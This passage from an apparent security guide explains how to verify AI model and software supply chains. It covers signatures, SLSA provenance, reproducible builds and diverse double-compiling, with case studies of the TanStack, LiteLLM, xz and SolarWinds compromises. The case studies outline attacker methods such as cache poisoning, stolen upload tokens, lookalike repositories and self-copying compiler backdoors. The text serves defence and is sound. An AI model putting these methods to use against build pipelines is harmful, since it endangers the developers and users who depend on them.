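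A random model is not a typical download, however, because the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). A modest number of publishers could therefore cover about half of all downloads.

Signatures also help only if somebody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how clusters of servers fetch models, found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that checking the signatures at download is still manual. The closest it found to an automatic check was a Sigstore add-on that verifies a model's signature before a program starts, but only if the cluster's operator has labelled that program for checking.

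### What a valid signature leaves open

If the files match, the signature is valid and the signer is the expected one, the recipient can be confident that somebody in control of the developer's account or key approved these exact files. That person may not have been the developer. *DiVerify* (2024) observes that a verifier cannot distinguish a legitimate signing from one on a compromised computer, because the verifier receives no evidence about the state of the signer's machine. Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises signers to protect their accounts with a second login factor and to monitor the log, but a recipient usually can't tell whether the signer has done either. If an automated service does the signing, an intruder who hijacks the release pipeline can get malicious files signed without stealing anyone's password.

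The signature also applies only to the signed files, but people who run models on their own computers often choose a quantized version, usually made by someone other than the developer. Quantization changes the weights and therefore every digest, so the developer's signature doesn't match the new files. The person who made the quantized version can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this shows only where the file came from. A dishonest converter could also validly sign a tampered version. To detect this, someone would have to repeat the conversion and compare the results, but Liu and Tsai found that none of 198 popular repositories of quantized models recorded everything needed to do so.

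NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so the signature would also cover anything an insider altered after training. Google (2025) recommends signing at training time, which leaves less time for such changes, but says the guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised.

A signature also doesn't show how a model behaves or what data it was trained on, and publishers often don't disclose that data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.1% of the Hugging Face models in its collection declared a training dataset in their metadata. The developers of Sigstore's signing tool hope to eventually sign information from a model's description too, but the accuracy of that information would still depend on the publisher.

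## Judging a signed release when the build pipeline may be compromised

When developers approve a change to the source code of the software around a model, an automated service called a build pipeline usually packages the code, signs it and uploads it to a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). This is safer than letting each developer upload packages from a laptop, because every release goes through the same steps on the same kind of machine. But an intruder who controls the pipeline can get malware signed too. Attackers did this to two widely used projects in 2026, and anyone who checked only the signatures would have installed the malware.

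### What a provenance record contains

A signature on a package shows whose key approved it, but not which source code the package came from or which machine built it. Many pipelines therefore also produce a provenance record, a statement about the package's origin. A common format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), the grading specification mentioned earlier. The main contents of a record are:

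- the digest of the finished package, which ties the record to one exact file
- the builder, meaning the service that ran the build, such as GitHub's hosted machines or Google Cloud Build
- the source, meaning the repository and the version of the code in it
- the parameters, meaning any settings that the person who started the build could choose, such as which build script to run

Even an accurate record doesn't show that the source code produces the package. A build script can copy a ready-made file from its inputs and present it as the output, and the record will then list that file's digest. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* treats this as harmless if the reader checks the source. If someone runs such a build from their own repository, the record will list that repository instead of the official one.

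### What each SLSA level requires

A provenance record can be trusted only as far as the service that generated it is protected. The Build Track in SLSA version 1.2 grades this protection.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build service automatically records how it built the package, and the producer passes the record on to users. Nobody has to sign it. | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of the code |
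| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record itself. | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build steps. | Tampering during the build |

SLSA's *Build* calls a Level 1 record "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2, forging a record takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform", so the level mainly deters unskilled attackers and people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Level 3 is the first level at which forgery should be beyond most attackers.

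Nobody can work out a package's SLSA level from a valid signature. Somebody has to study the build service's design and decide how far to trust records signed with its key, which SLSA describes as difficult and expensive manual work. The level is therefore partly an opinion about the build service, and a customer who is told "Level 3" should ask whose opinion it is.

Build levels give no protection if the source code is malicious. In one of SLSA's examples, attackers broke into the server that hosted the PHP programming language's source code and added two malicious changes. A Level 3 service would have built that code faithfully and recorded the build accurately.

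Version 1.2 therefore adds a Source Track, which grades how a project manages its code. In a draft of the SLSA Source Track, Level 1 requires a modern version control system. Level 2 covers the history and provenance of changes. Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of technical controls, such as a ban on direct changes to the main branch, and Level 4 adds review by a second person. The resulting records can show whether these protections were active when a change was added, whether anyone reviewed it, and which accounts took part.

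Even at the highest level on both tracks, SLSA doesn't address a producer who sets out to publish malicious software, and it doesn't measure code quality. A package's level also doesn't cover its dependencies, so a program with excellent provenance can load a library that has none.

### Checking a record against a written expectation

A provenance record is valid if a recognised build service signed it and the digest in it matches the downloaded file. Anyone can therefore put malware in their own repository, build it on a public service and get a valid record. The record is useful to a customer only if they have already written down what a genuine one should contain.

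Suppose a company called Example AI publishes a program that loads model weights and answers requests. A customer has written down how the company normally builds the program and now compares those notes with the build record for a new version. The values are invented.

| Field | Written expectation | Record for the new version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | 9d41… (calculated from the download) | 9d41… | Match |
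| Builder | GitHub's hosted machines | GitHub's hosted machines | Match |
| Repository | example-ai/server | examp1e-ai/server | Mismatch |
| Branch | main | main | Match |
| Build script | release.yml | release.yml | Match |
| Other parameters | None | None | Match |

The signature on this record is valid, so a tool that checks only validity would accept the package. The comparison shows a digit 1 in place of the letter *l*. A person skimming the record could easily miss that, so it is better to have software compare the fields exactly.

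Checking the other rows catches different attacks, each of which SLSA describes. An attacker might build from an experimental branch of the right repository, where nobody reviews changes. They might use the project's debugging script, or a compiler setting that switches on hidden behaviour, or move the build to a less protected service and tamper with it there. In each case, the signature can be valid and only one field will be wrong. If the attacker edits that field afterwards, the signature no longer matches the record.

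The expectation needs protection too, because anyone who can change it can make a malicious package pass. In SLSA's example, a registry keeps the expected repository in a settings file that the package's producer can edit. An attacker who breaks into the producer's account adds a second repository to the file and publishes from it. SLSA's remedy is to require a second person to approve such changes. A customer who keeps a private copy of the expectation avoids this problem, but has to update it whenever the producer moves its code or reorganises its builds, and might approve an attacker's change by mistake.

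Few customers will do this by hand for every package they use. SLSA suggests that registries could reject an upload that didn't come from the project's official repository, and that installation tools could reject a package from an untrusted builder. It also defines a format for a signed summary, which a verifier publishes after checking several kinds of record. This saves others the work, but they have to trust the verifier's judgement about what to accept.

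### Valid provenance for malicious packages: TanStack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in six minutes. Each package received two malicious versions, according to the vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-45321* (Tenable, 2026). The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

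The attackers exploited the way TanStack had set up its automated jobs on GitHub. A code change proposed by an outsider triggered a job that ran the outsider's code with too much access. This job left altered files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs can reuse, and TanStack's release job loaded them. The attackers' code then ran inside the genuine release job, where it took the temporary login token that identified the job to other services and used it to publish the packages.

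Each malicious package had a provenance record with a valid signature, made through Sigstore under the release job's identity. The records accurately listed GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack/router as the repository, and the release workflow (a scripted series of automated steps) on the main branch. A customer who compared the records with a written expectation, as in the table above, would have found a match in every row, so the check would not have revealed the attack.

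Several reports described the packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. If so, Level 3 would have failed at its main purpose, which is to prevent tampering during a build. The SLSA project's own analysis says the reports were wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record but doesn't require the service to isolate builds from one another. The analysis lists three isolation rules from Level 3 that the attack broke:

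- One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses. The outsider's job did this to the release job.
- A build must not be able to reach the build service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. Code inside the release job could take the token that allowed it to sign in TanStack's name.
- A build must not be able to affect the environment of a later build. The altered files stayed in the shared cache until the release job picked them up.

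The project has an interest in showing that its highest build level would have stopped the attack. Its argument is still convincing, because version 1.0 of the specification already required a Level 3 service to prevent cache poisoning. Customers also had no easy way to notice the difference, because the signature verifies the same way at both levels.

Level 2 provenance is still useful. An attacker who registers an impostor package can't produce a record that lists the genuine project's repository unless they can run code in the genuine pipeline, as the TanStack attackers could.

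A project on GitHub currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own. Customers then have to trust whoever controls that workflow, but no longer every developer who can influence the project's pipeline. According to SLSA, "the trust root moves rather than disappears". This is probably an improvement, since a few specialists can look after one workflow better than thousands of projects can look after their own, but it also makes the shared workflow a more valuable target.

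The one public sign that something was wrong was that both runs of the release workflow that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow never reached its normal publishing step, but by then the attackers' code had used the token to upload the packages directly. Ordinary tools for checking SLSA provenance don't check whether the run succeeded. A customer who did would have seen that the packages came from a failed run, which should not have published anything according to the workflow's script.

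According to SLSA's analysis, an alert for packages from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic. TanStack had no internal alert, but it learned of the attack from an outsider, and Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* puts the detection at only 20 to 26 minutes after publication. The technology site devtake, citing TanStack's own review, reports that removal took much longer because npm's rules prevented TanStack from immediately withdrawing packages that other packages depended on. Holding each package back until its run had succeeded would have helped more than an alert. Even this would have worked only because the malware happened to break the tests. SLSA concedes that an attacker with full control of a trusted build can still produce a record that meets every expectation.

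The damage continued after the packages were gone. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, says the attack reached it the same day. The security company Mandiant began examining Grafana's logs on 1 June and found no evidence of tampering in the code it delivers to users.

### LiteLLM's stolen upload token

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software call more than 100 language models through a single interface. Companies often run it as a gateway that holds their access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so malware in LiteLLM can steal all those keys at once. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026, using quite different methods.

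The first attack came on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, when attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. Both stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a version. Attackers had altered Trivy a few days earlier, and the altered tool took the token LiteLLM used to upload to PyPI.

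With that token, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI from anywhere. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that they bypassed LiteLLM's GitHub repository, so a developer reading the source code there would have found nothing wrong. PyPI accepted the upload because the token was genuine, and it could not detect that the person using the token wasn't from LiteLLM.

Provenance is well suited to catching this kind of attack. The attackers had an upload token but did not build the packages in LiteLLM's pipeline, so they should not have been able to get a provenance record from it. A customer who required such a record would have rejected both versions. But this check only works if genuine releases always have a record, since otherwise a missing one is not evidence of an attack. LiteLLM's releases seem not to have met that condition in March, because the project adopted the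 relevant PyPI feature only afterwards.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack by crashing someone's machine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that customers using its official container image (a package containing a program and everything it needs to run) were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components. In August, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

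### LiteLLM's pipeline and the lookalike repository

After the March attack, LiteLLM strengthened its releases. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the later attack, lists the main changes. LiteLLM moved its release process to a separate repository, began signing its container images, and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing. Trusted Publishing accepts uploads from a named pipeline instead of requiring a long-lived token, so a thief could no longer repeat the March attack by copying one token.

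On 21 October, attackers used the new pipeline to release a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) later wrote that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account, which corrects several of its earlier statements. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter that system and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then obtained tokens for two engineers.

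The release repository contained a setting for where to fetch LiteLLM's source code. The attacker changed it from BerriAI/litellm, the official repository, to Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike with an extra hyphen. Such a change normally required reviewers' approval, which the attacker failed to get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the requirement.

Starting a release also required a second approval, which normally came from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, staff had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so they could publish fixes more often. Because the rule checked only that two accounts had agreed, the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Jensen and Wang admit that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the stricter rule anyway.

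The pipeline published the package on PyPI at about 11:39 UTC and the container images seven minutes later. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the later timeline. The attacker deleted the records of the pipeline's runs at 11:53, and a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The last malicious images disappeared at 14:20, after LiteLLM woke the people with access to the container registry. PyTorchKR cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads, which includes automatic copying and so overstates the number of affected machines.

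Checking the signature would not have warned customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, writes that the signature and origin looked correct because the real pipeline had produced them. The published accounts don't reproduce a provenance record for the release, so it isn't clear which repository such a record would have listed.

This matters because the build involved two repositories. If the record listed the one the pipeline fetched the code from, a customer comparing it with a written expectation would have found the extra hyphen and rejected the package. This is almost exactly SLSA's example of a build from an unofficial copy of the code. But records often list the repository that contains the release workflow, as TanStack's did. For LiteLLM, that was the genuine release repository, so the comparison would have passed. A customer relying on the source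 field should therefore find out which repository it lists, and a project that fetches its code from a second repository should record that one as well.

Better isolation between builds wouldn't have solved the problem, because the attacker gave the pipeline different instructions rather than interfering with a build in progress. A source record for the release repository might have helped by showing that someone had switched off the repository's protection just before the release. Even so, a customer would have needed a rule that rejected releases after such a change, and an organisation's owner may sometimes have an honest reason to switch the protection off.

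Comparing the package with the public source code would also have revealed the attack. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes such a comparison by the security company SafeDep. The source package on PyPI differed from version 1.107.0 on GitHub but matched a slightly later version of the official code, apart from five edited files. The suspicious edit added one line to a settings file, and that line added the malware to the installable packages. No public version of LiteLLM's code contained it.

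The other four edits were harmless, and at least two genuine LiteLLM releases had them too. An automatic tool that required an exact match would also have flagged those genuine releases, and people tend to ignore tools that raise false alarms. A project can make the comparison far more useful by publishing exactly what is in its repository.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack and switched to Sigstore's keyless signing in November. Keyless signing wouldn't have prevented the October release, because the genuine pipeline would still have signed the images. But it could help investigators, since an attacker who deletes a pipeline's run records can't delete the entry in Sigstore's public log.

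### What waiting can catch

The best-known attack on a build pipeline was discovered in 2020, when investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system at SolarWinds, whose Orion software many companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. The attackers had installed a program that inserted malicious code during each build. SolarWinds then signed the results and sent them to customers as ordinary updates. The case is SLSA's main example of tampering during a build, and according to SLSA, higher build levels would have made such an attack harder.

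The three 2026 attacks lasted minutes or hours, so a customer who waited a few days before installing each new version would have avoided them all. Cornelißen recommends this delay, along with pinning every package and image. Pinning would have helped in October, when the attacker moved LiteLLM's "latest" label to a malicious image.

Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. SolarWinds' customers received malicious updates for months before anyone noticed, so a delay of a few days would not have protected them. Waiting also postpones security fixes. LiteLLM was preparing to disclose a vulnerability on 27 October, less than a week after the attack, and customers who delayed that update would have stayed exposed to a publicly known flaw. A sensible compromise is to wait by default but install urgent fixes sooner, after comparing the code more carefully.

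### Which checks notice which tampering

The table applies when the customer requires a provenance record and compares it with a written expectation. In an independent rebuild, someone outside the project builds the same source code on their own machines and compares the result with the published package.

| Where tampering occurs | Example | Checks that can notice | Checks that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
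| Source: a malicious change in the official repository | PHP | Code review; source records showing who approved the change | Signature; build provenance; independent rebuild |
| Source: the pipeline fetches code from the wrong repository | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Provenance, if it lists the repository that the code came from; comparison with the official code; independent rebuild from the official code | Signature; the builder listed in the provenance |
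| Build: altered files or tools in the pipeline | TanStack; SolarWinds | Independent rebuild, if the source code is available; the run's status, if the attack makes the run fail | Signature; every field of the provenance |
| Publication: an upload with a stolen token | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Provenance, if all genuine releases have it; comparison with the official code | The registry's check of the token; the digest shown by the registry |

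## Rebuilding from source and checking the compiler

The attackers behind TanStack's malicious packages and LiteLLM's October release used the projects' own pipelines, so the packages looked genuine. An independent rebuild doesn't rely on those pipelines. If its result differs from the published package, something other than the source code affected one of them.

This check suits the open-source programs around a model. Customers can't rebuild a supplier's private serving software, although an auditor with access to the code could. Customers also can't rebuild the weights this way, because re-running a large training job is much harder than rebuilding a program.

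### What the second builder does

A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce the same output, bit for bit. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes how this lets people compare the outputs of several independent builders, so an intruder has to corrupt all the builders in the same way to avoid notice.

Debian, a Linux operating system made up of thousands of separately built packages, has one of the most developed rebuilding efforts. A rebuild there works roughly as follows:

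1. The rebuilder downloads the published package, its source code and its .buildinfo file, a record of the compiler and other tools used in the original build.
2. They install the same versions of those tools on a machine that the original builder doesn't control.
3. They build the source code.
4. They compare the new package with the published one, bit for bit.

The recorded versions matter because a newer compiler may translate the same code into different instructions. A server program called rebuilderd automates the process for whole collections of packages. Another tool, diffoscope, shows where two files differ.

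Building a package twice in a test system is easier than rebuilding the official files, but it doesn't check what users download. If an intruder controlled Debian's official build machine, two test builds elsewhere would both be clean and match each other, while users downloaded something else. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that popularised the method, calls this distinction essential because only rebuilding the official files can show whether the official build system is compromised.

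### Why honest builds differ

Most mismatches have innocent causes, and developers have standard ways of removing the common ones.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current date into a file | Use a fixed date taken from the source, through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Paths | The compiler records the name of the folder it ran in | Build in the same folder, or replace its name with a fixed one |
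| File order | Different disks list the same files in different orders | Sort the list first |
| Parallelism | Tasks running at the same time finish in a different order | Combine their results in a fixed order |
| Details of the machine | The build records the time zone or the operating system's version | Remove the detail or set it to a fixed value |
| Random numbers | The build chooses a new identifier each time | Fix the starting value of the random number generator |
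| Downloads | The build fetches a file that has since changed | Keep a copy of the original file with the source |

Some of these problems are simple to fix across a whole system. McRae (2020) reported in *Reproducible builds progress report #3* that Arch Linux had corrected a file-order problem by rebuilding packages with a newer version of its packaging tool. Developers can also look for such problems in advance with disorderfs, which deliberately makes the file system behave unpredictably during a build.

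Downloads during a build are harder to catch because they may not change the result until later. Arch Linux's rebuild server reported the text-search program grep as reproducible, but a user running their own server got a different result. The build fetched translations from a remote site. The user suggested periodically rebuilding packages that had already passed.

*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) studied more than 709,000 builds from nixpkgs, the package collection behind the Linux system NixOS. Build dates caused about 15% of the mismatches. *Nix* (2026), which reviews that study, attributes another 2.2% to environment variables (settings that programs read from the system), 2.2% to build identifiers and 1.3% to details of the operating system. Together, these causes explain only about a fifth of the mismatches, and somebody has to investigate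 the rest case by case.

### How much software passes

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now stops new packages from advancing towards the next stable release, forky, if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and stops updates to packages that used to reproduce and no longer do. The release team can grant exceptions. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that, at the time of the change, rebuilders had reproduced over 98% of forky's official packages on every type of processor. Reproducible Builds' status page lists 95.4% for ordinary PCs and servers in Debian's separate test system, which builds each package twice.

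NixOS similarly reported in February 2025 that 2,551 of the 2,641 components involved in building its minimal installer (96.6%) were reproducible. Its testers caution that they can't guarantee reproducibility, since a package might still vary under conditions they haven't tried. In the wider nixpkgs collection, the rate rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023.

AI software usually depends heavily on Python packages, which do much worse. *No Snake Oil* (2026), summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), examined 12,180 popular PyPI releases using two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published packages. The researchers also wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% for one tool and 78.9% for the other. A user who relies on these results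 has to trust the program's rules about which differences are harmless.

Container images may be even less reproducible. In a study of 2,000 code repositories, described in the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026), only 56% produced an image. Of those, 2.7% gave identical images each time without changes to the build setup.

How strongly a mismatch suggests tampering depends on these rates. Suppose the odds that a system is sound are 49:1, as in the earlier example, and that a tampered package never matches an honest rebuild. If 98% of sound packages match, a mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.02 and leaves them about even, so somebody should investigate at once. If only 15.4% of sound packages match, a mismatch multiplies the odds by about 0.85 and leaves them at 41:1, so it is only weak evidence of tampering. A match is strong evidence of soundness in both cases, but few Python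 users will get one.

Rebuilding also becomes harder with time. Another study in the July report covers F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps that tests each app for reproducibility when publishing it. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test. They could build 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the versions still passed. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. Anyone who might need to check a release years later should keep the tools and libraries as well as the source code.

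Customers rarely have to rebuild the software themselves. *Lila* (2026) describes a system that collects build results for Nix packages from many independent builders in a shared database. This spreads the work and makes a single dishonest builder easier to notice, provided the builders are in fact independent.

### xz and the choice of source archive

The xz backdoor of 2024 shows that a successful rebuild can miss malicious code. xz is a compression program included in most Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent contributor and eventually became a maintainer. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the two releases with the backdoor, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, to 24 February and 9 March 2024. On several Linux systems, the backdoor affected OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log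 in to machines remotely.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using more processor time than usual. He explained in his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), that part of the backdoor in xz was only in the release archives, the packaged source files that the project published for each version. The public repository contained other parts, disguised as test files, but not the instructions that activated them. The archives that GitHub generates directly from the repository also lacked those instructions.

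A rebuilder's result would therefore have depended on which source they used.

| Source code used for the rebuild | Does the rebuilt program contain the backdoor? | Does it match the program that users received? |
|---|---|---|
| The project's release archive | Yes | Yes |
| The public repository | No | No |
| The public repository, if the attacker had put the whole backdoor there | Yes | Yes |

Linux distributions normally build from release archives, as in the top row. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. The match is still good evidence that the distribution's build machine built the package correctly from the archive. It had a weight of 1 for the claim that xz was safe, because the backdoored source passed as easily as clean source would have.

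Legitimate release archives often contain extra files generated by the developer's tools, so comparing archives with the repository would raise false alarms, as it would have for LiteLLM's genuine releases. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) describes an attempt to regenerate an xz release archive from the repository. The author gave up because the available version of one tool was too new to recreate the maintainers' setup.

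Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests comparing the finished programs instead. A related paper, *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), proposes building a package from two independently obtained source archives and checking whether the results are identical. Differences between the archives then matter only if they affect the program. This check would probably have exposed the xz backdoor, but only if somebody had been running it regularly.

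The rebuilder also has to find the right version in the repository. Developers normally label each release there, but labels can be missing or wrong. *VCAligner*, a third study in the July report, examined 2,984 popular Python packages and found that relying on labels appeared to work for 85%. It matches the packages' contents to the repository's history instead.

None of this helps when the repository itself is malicious, as with PHP (the table's last row). Jia Tan may have kept part of the backdoor out of the repository because people were more likely to read the repository than the archive. A report of a successful rebuild should therefore name the exact source used, and somebody still has to review that source.

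### A compiler that copies its own backdoor

Even if the source code contains no malware, how much a match proves depends on the tools both builders used. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, is itself a program that had to be compiled, usually with an earlier version of the same compiler. Rebuilders who install the compiler version listed in a package's .buildinfo file often get the same compiler file the original builder used. If that file adds malware to the programs it compiles, both builders produce the same infected package.

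A cryptographic proof of the build has the same limitation. The February report also describes work by Ron and Monperrus, who run a compiler in a special environment that produces a proof of which compiler processed which source code. The proof could save others from repeating the build, but it would be equally valid if the compiler were malicious.

This problem is more than fifty years old. In 1972, the US Air Force began examining the security of Multics, an early operating system shared by many users. Cox recounts in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that Paul Karger and Roger Schell, in the resulting 1974 report, considered how someone might hide a backdoor in the system and realised that an intruder could put one in the compiler. The compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled, so it could copy the backdoor into each new version of itself.

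Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He described a compiler that added a backdoor to the Unix login program whenever it compiled it. When the compiler compiled its own source code, it added the instructions for inserting the backdoor, and for copying themselves, to the new compiler. Thompson could then remove the malicious code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would inherit the malicious code from the one before.

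Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. He concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code, and that the same trick could work in other tools or even inside a processor. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement that it contains no hidden malware.

That advice is uncomfortable for anyone judging a modern system, which includes work by thousands of strangers. Jia Tan's years of helpful contributions also show that an attacker can earn other developers' trust. But Thompson's argument depends on people having no independent way to check the compiler, and they now have at least a partial one.

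### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed *diverse double-compiling* from a short suggestion that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The test uses a second compiler to check whether a suspect compiler corresponds to its source code.

Let *s* be the compiler's source code, *A* the suspect compiler and *T* a second, trusted compiler. C(*s*, *X*) means the program that results from compiling *s* with compiler *X*. In the common case where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the test has four steps:

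1. Compile the source with the trusted compiler: *P* = C(*s*, *T*).
2. Use the result to compile the same source again: *Q* = C(*s*, *P*).
3. Compile the source with the suspect compiler: *R* = C(*s*, *A*). Check that *R* is identical to *A*.
4. Compare *Q* with *R*, bit for bit.

The method doesn't require two different compilers to give identical output, though *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* says people often think it does. *P* and *R* will normally look quite different, because *T* and *A* choose different instructions for the same source code. But *P* should *behave* as *s* specifies, and so should *A* if it hasn't been tampered with. When *P* and *A* then compile *s*, they should make the same choices and produce identical files.

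The pair ⟨*behaviour*, *style*⟩ represents a compiled program, where *behaviour* is what the program does and *style* is the compiler whose way of choosing instructions shaped the file. The symbol *e* represents a hidden extra behaviour that copies itself into new compilers.

| Program | If *A* is clean | If *A* is subverted |
|---|---|---|
| *P*, compiled by *T* | ⟨*s*, *T*⟩ | ⟨*s*, *T*⟩ |
| *Q*, compiled by *P* | ⟨*s*, *s*⟩ | ⟨*s*, *s*⟩ |
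| *R*, compiled by *A* | ⟨*s*, *s*⟩ | ⟨*s* + *e*, *s*⟩ |
| Does *Q* match *R*? | Yes | No |

The check in step 3 doesn't expose a self-copying backdoor, because a subverted compiler can reproduce itself perfectly. The check is still necessary because *A* might add malware when it compiles login programs but not when it compiles its own source code. *R* would then be clean and match *Q*, and only the difference between *R* and *A* would reveal the problem.

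The trusted compiler doesn't have to be free of malware. If *T* has a backdoor that *s* doesn't trigger, *P* and *Q* are unaffected. If *T* adds a different self-copying behaviour, *f*, to the compiler, *Q* becomes ⟨*s* + *f*, *s*⟩. This doesn't match *R*, whether *A* is clean or contains *e*, so the tester learns that at least one of the compilers is suspect. The test gives false reassurance only if *T* adds the same *e*, which makes *Q* and *R* both ⟨*s* + *e*, *s*⟩.

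Attackers therefore have to subvert both compilers in the same way, without knowing which second compiler a tester will choose. The tester can pick one after the attack, or even write one privately. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that *T* shares the subversion if *A* is subverted. If clean compilers always pass, a pass has a weight of about 100 and raises the odds that *A* is clean from 49:1 to 4,900:1. Repeating the test with a third compiler could raise them further, unless it shares code or a manufacturer with the second.

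The conclusion also rests on several other assumptions:

- **The trusted compiler can handle the source.** It must understand the same programming language, including any unusual features that *s* uses.
- **The compiler described by *s* always gives the same output for the same input.** *T* doesn't have to, as long as *P* behaves correctly.
- **The tester knows the other inputs.** A different library, setting or folder name can change the result.
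- **The computer and the comparison tool are honest.** An operating system that altered the files could make them match.

If these hold and the files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. Wheeler proved this formally, and a computer checked the proof. The source code could still be malicious or do something users wouldn't expect. Wheeler cites a Microsoft compiler that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding calls to a data-collection feature to people's programs. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't normally detect this, but it does make reading the source worthwhile, because a reviewer then knows that the compiler contains nothing else.

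### Tests on real compilers

In 2005, Wheeler applied the method to tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. The files didn't match at first, and it took him a long time to find out why. A bug made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary in some cases. tcc also stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but filled only 10, so the other two contained leftover data. After he changed the source to avoid both problems, the files were identical.

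He also tested a pair of small Lisp compilers, one of which another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The clean one passed and the corrupted one failed. Comparing the files quickly showed that the corrupted compiler was checking for a login program, which a clean compiler has no reason to do.

GCC was the hardest test. In 2009, Wheeler wanted to check the copy that came with Fedora, a widely used Linux system, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough information to recreate it. Instead, he built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler as *T*. He chose this version, which was already old, because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile the newer ones he tried.

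Again, the first results didn't match. GCC had recorded the name of the working folder in its files. Its build process also reused a library from an earlier stage, although the documentation said it rebuilt everything. Once Wheeler corrected for both, the results were identical.

These tests show that the method works on a large, practical compiler and can catch a real subversion. They don't show that the GCC on people's computers in 2009 was clean, since he tested a copy he had made for the experiment. They also show that a mismatch can take a lot of work to explain. Much of that work would be unnecessary if compilers came with complete build records, as Debian packages now do.

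Wheeler's GCC test covered the C compiler but not the operating system or the other tools used to build a program. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an ordinary build tool other than the compiler can carry a self-copying backdoor. In the experiment, the backdoor reached nearly every program in a complete NixOS installer, and no build or functional test failed.

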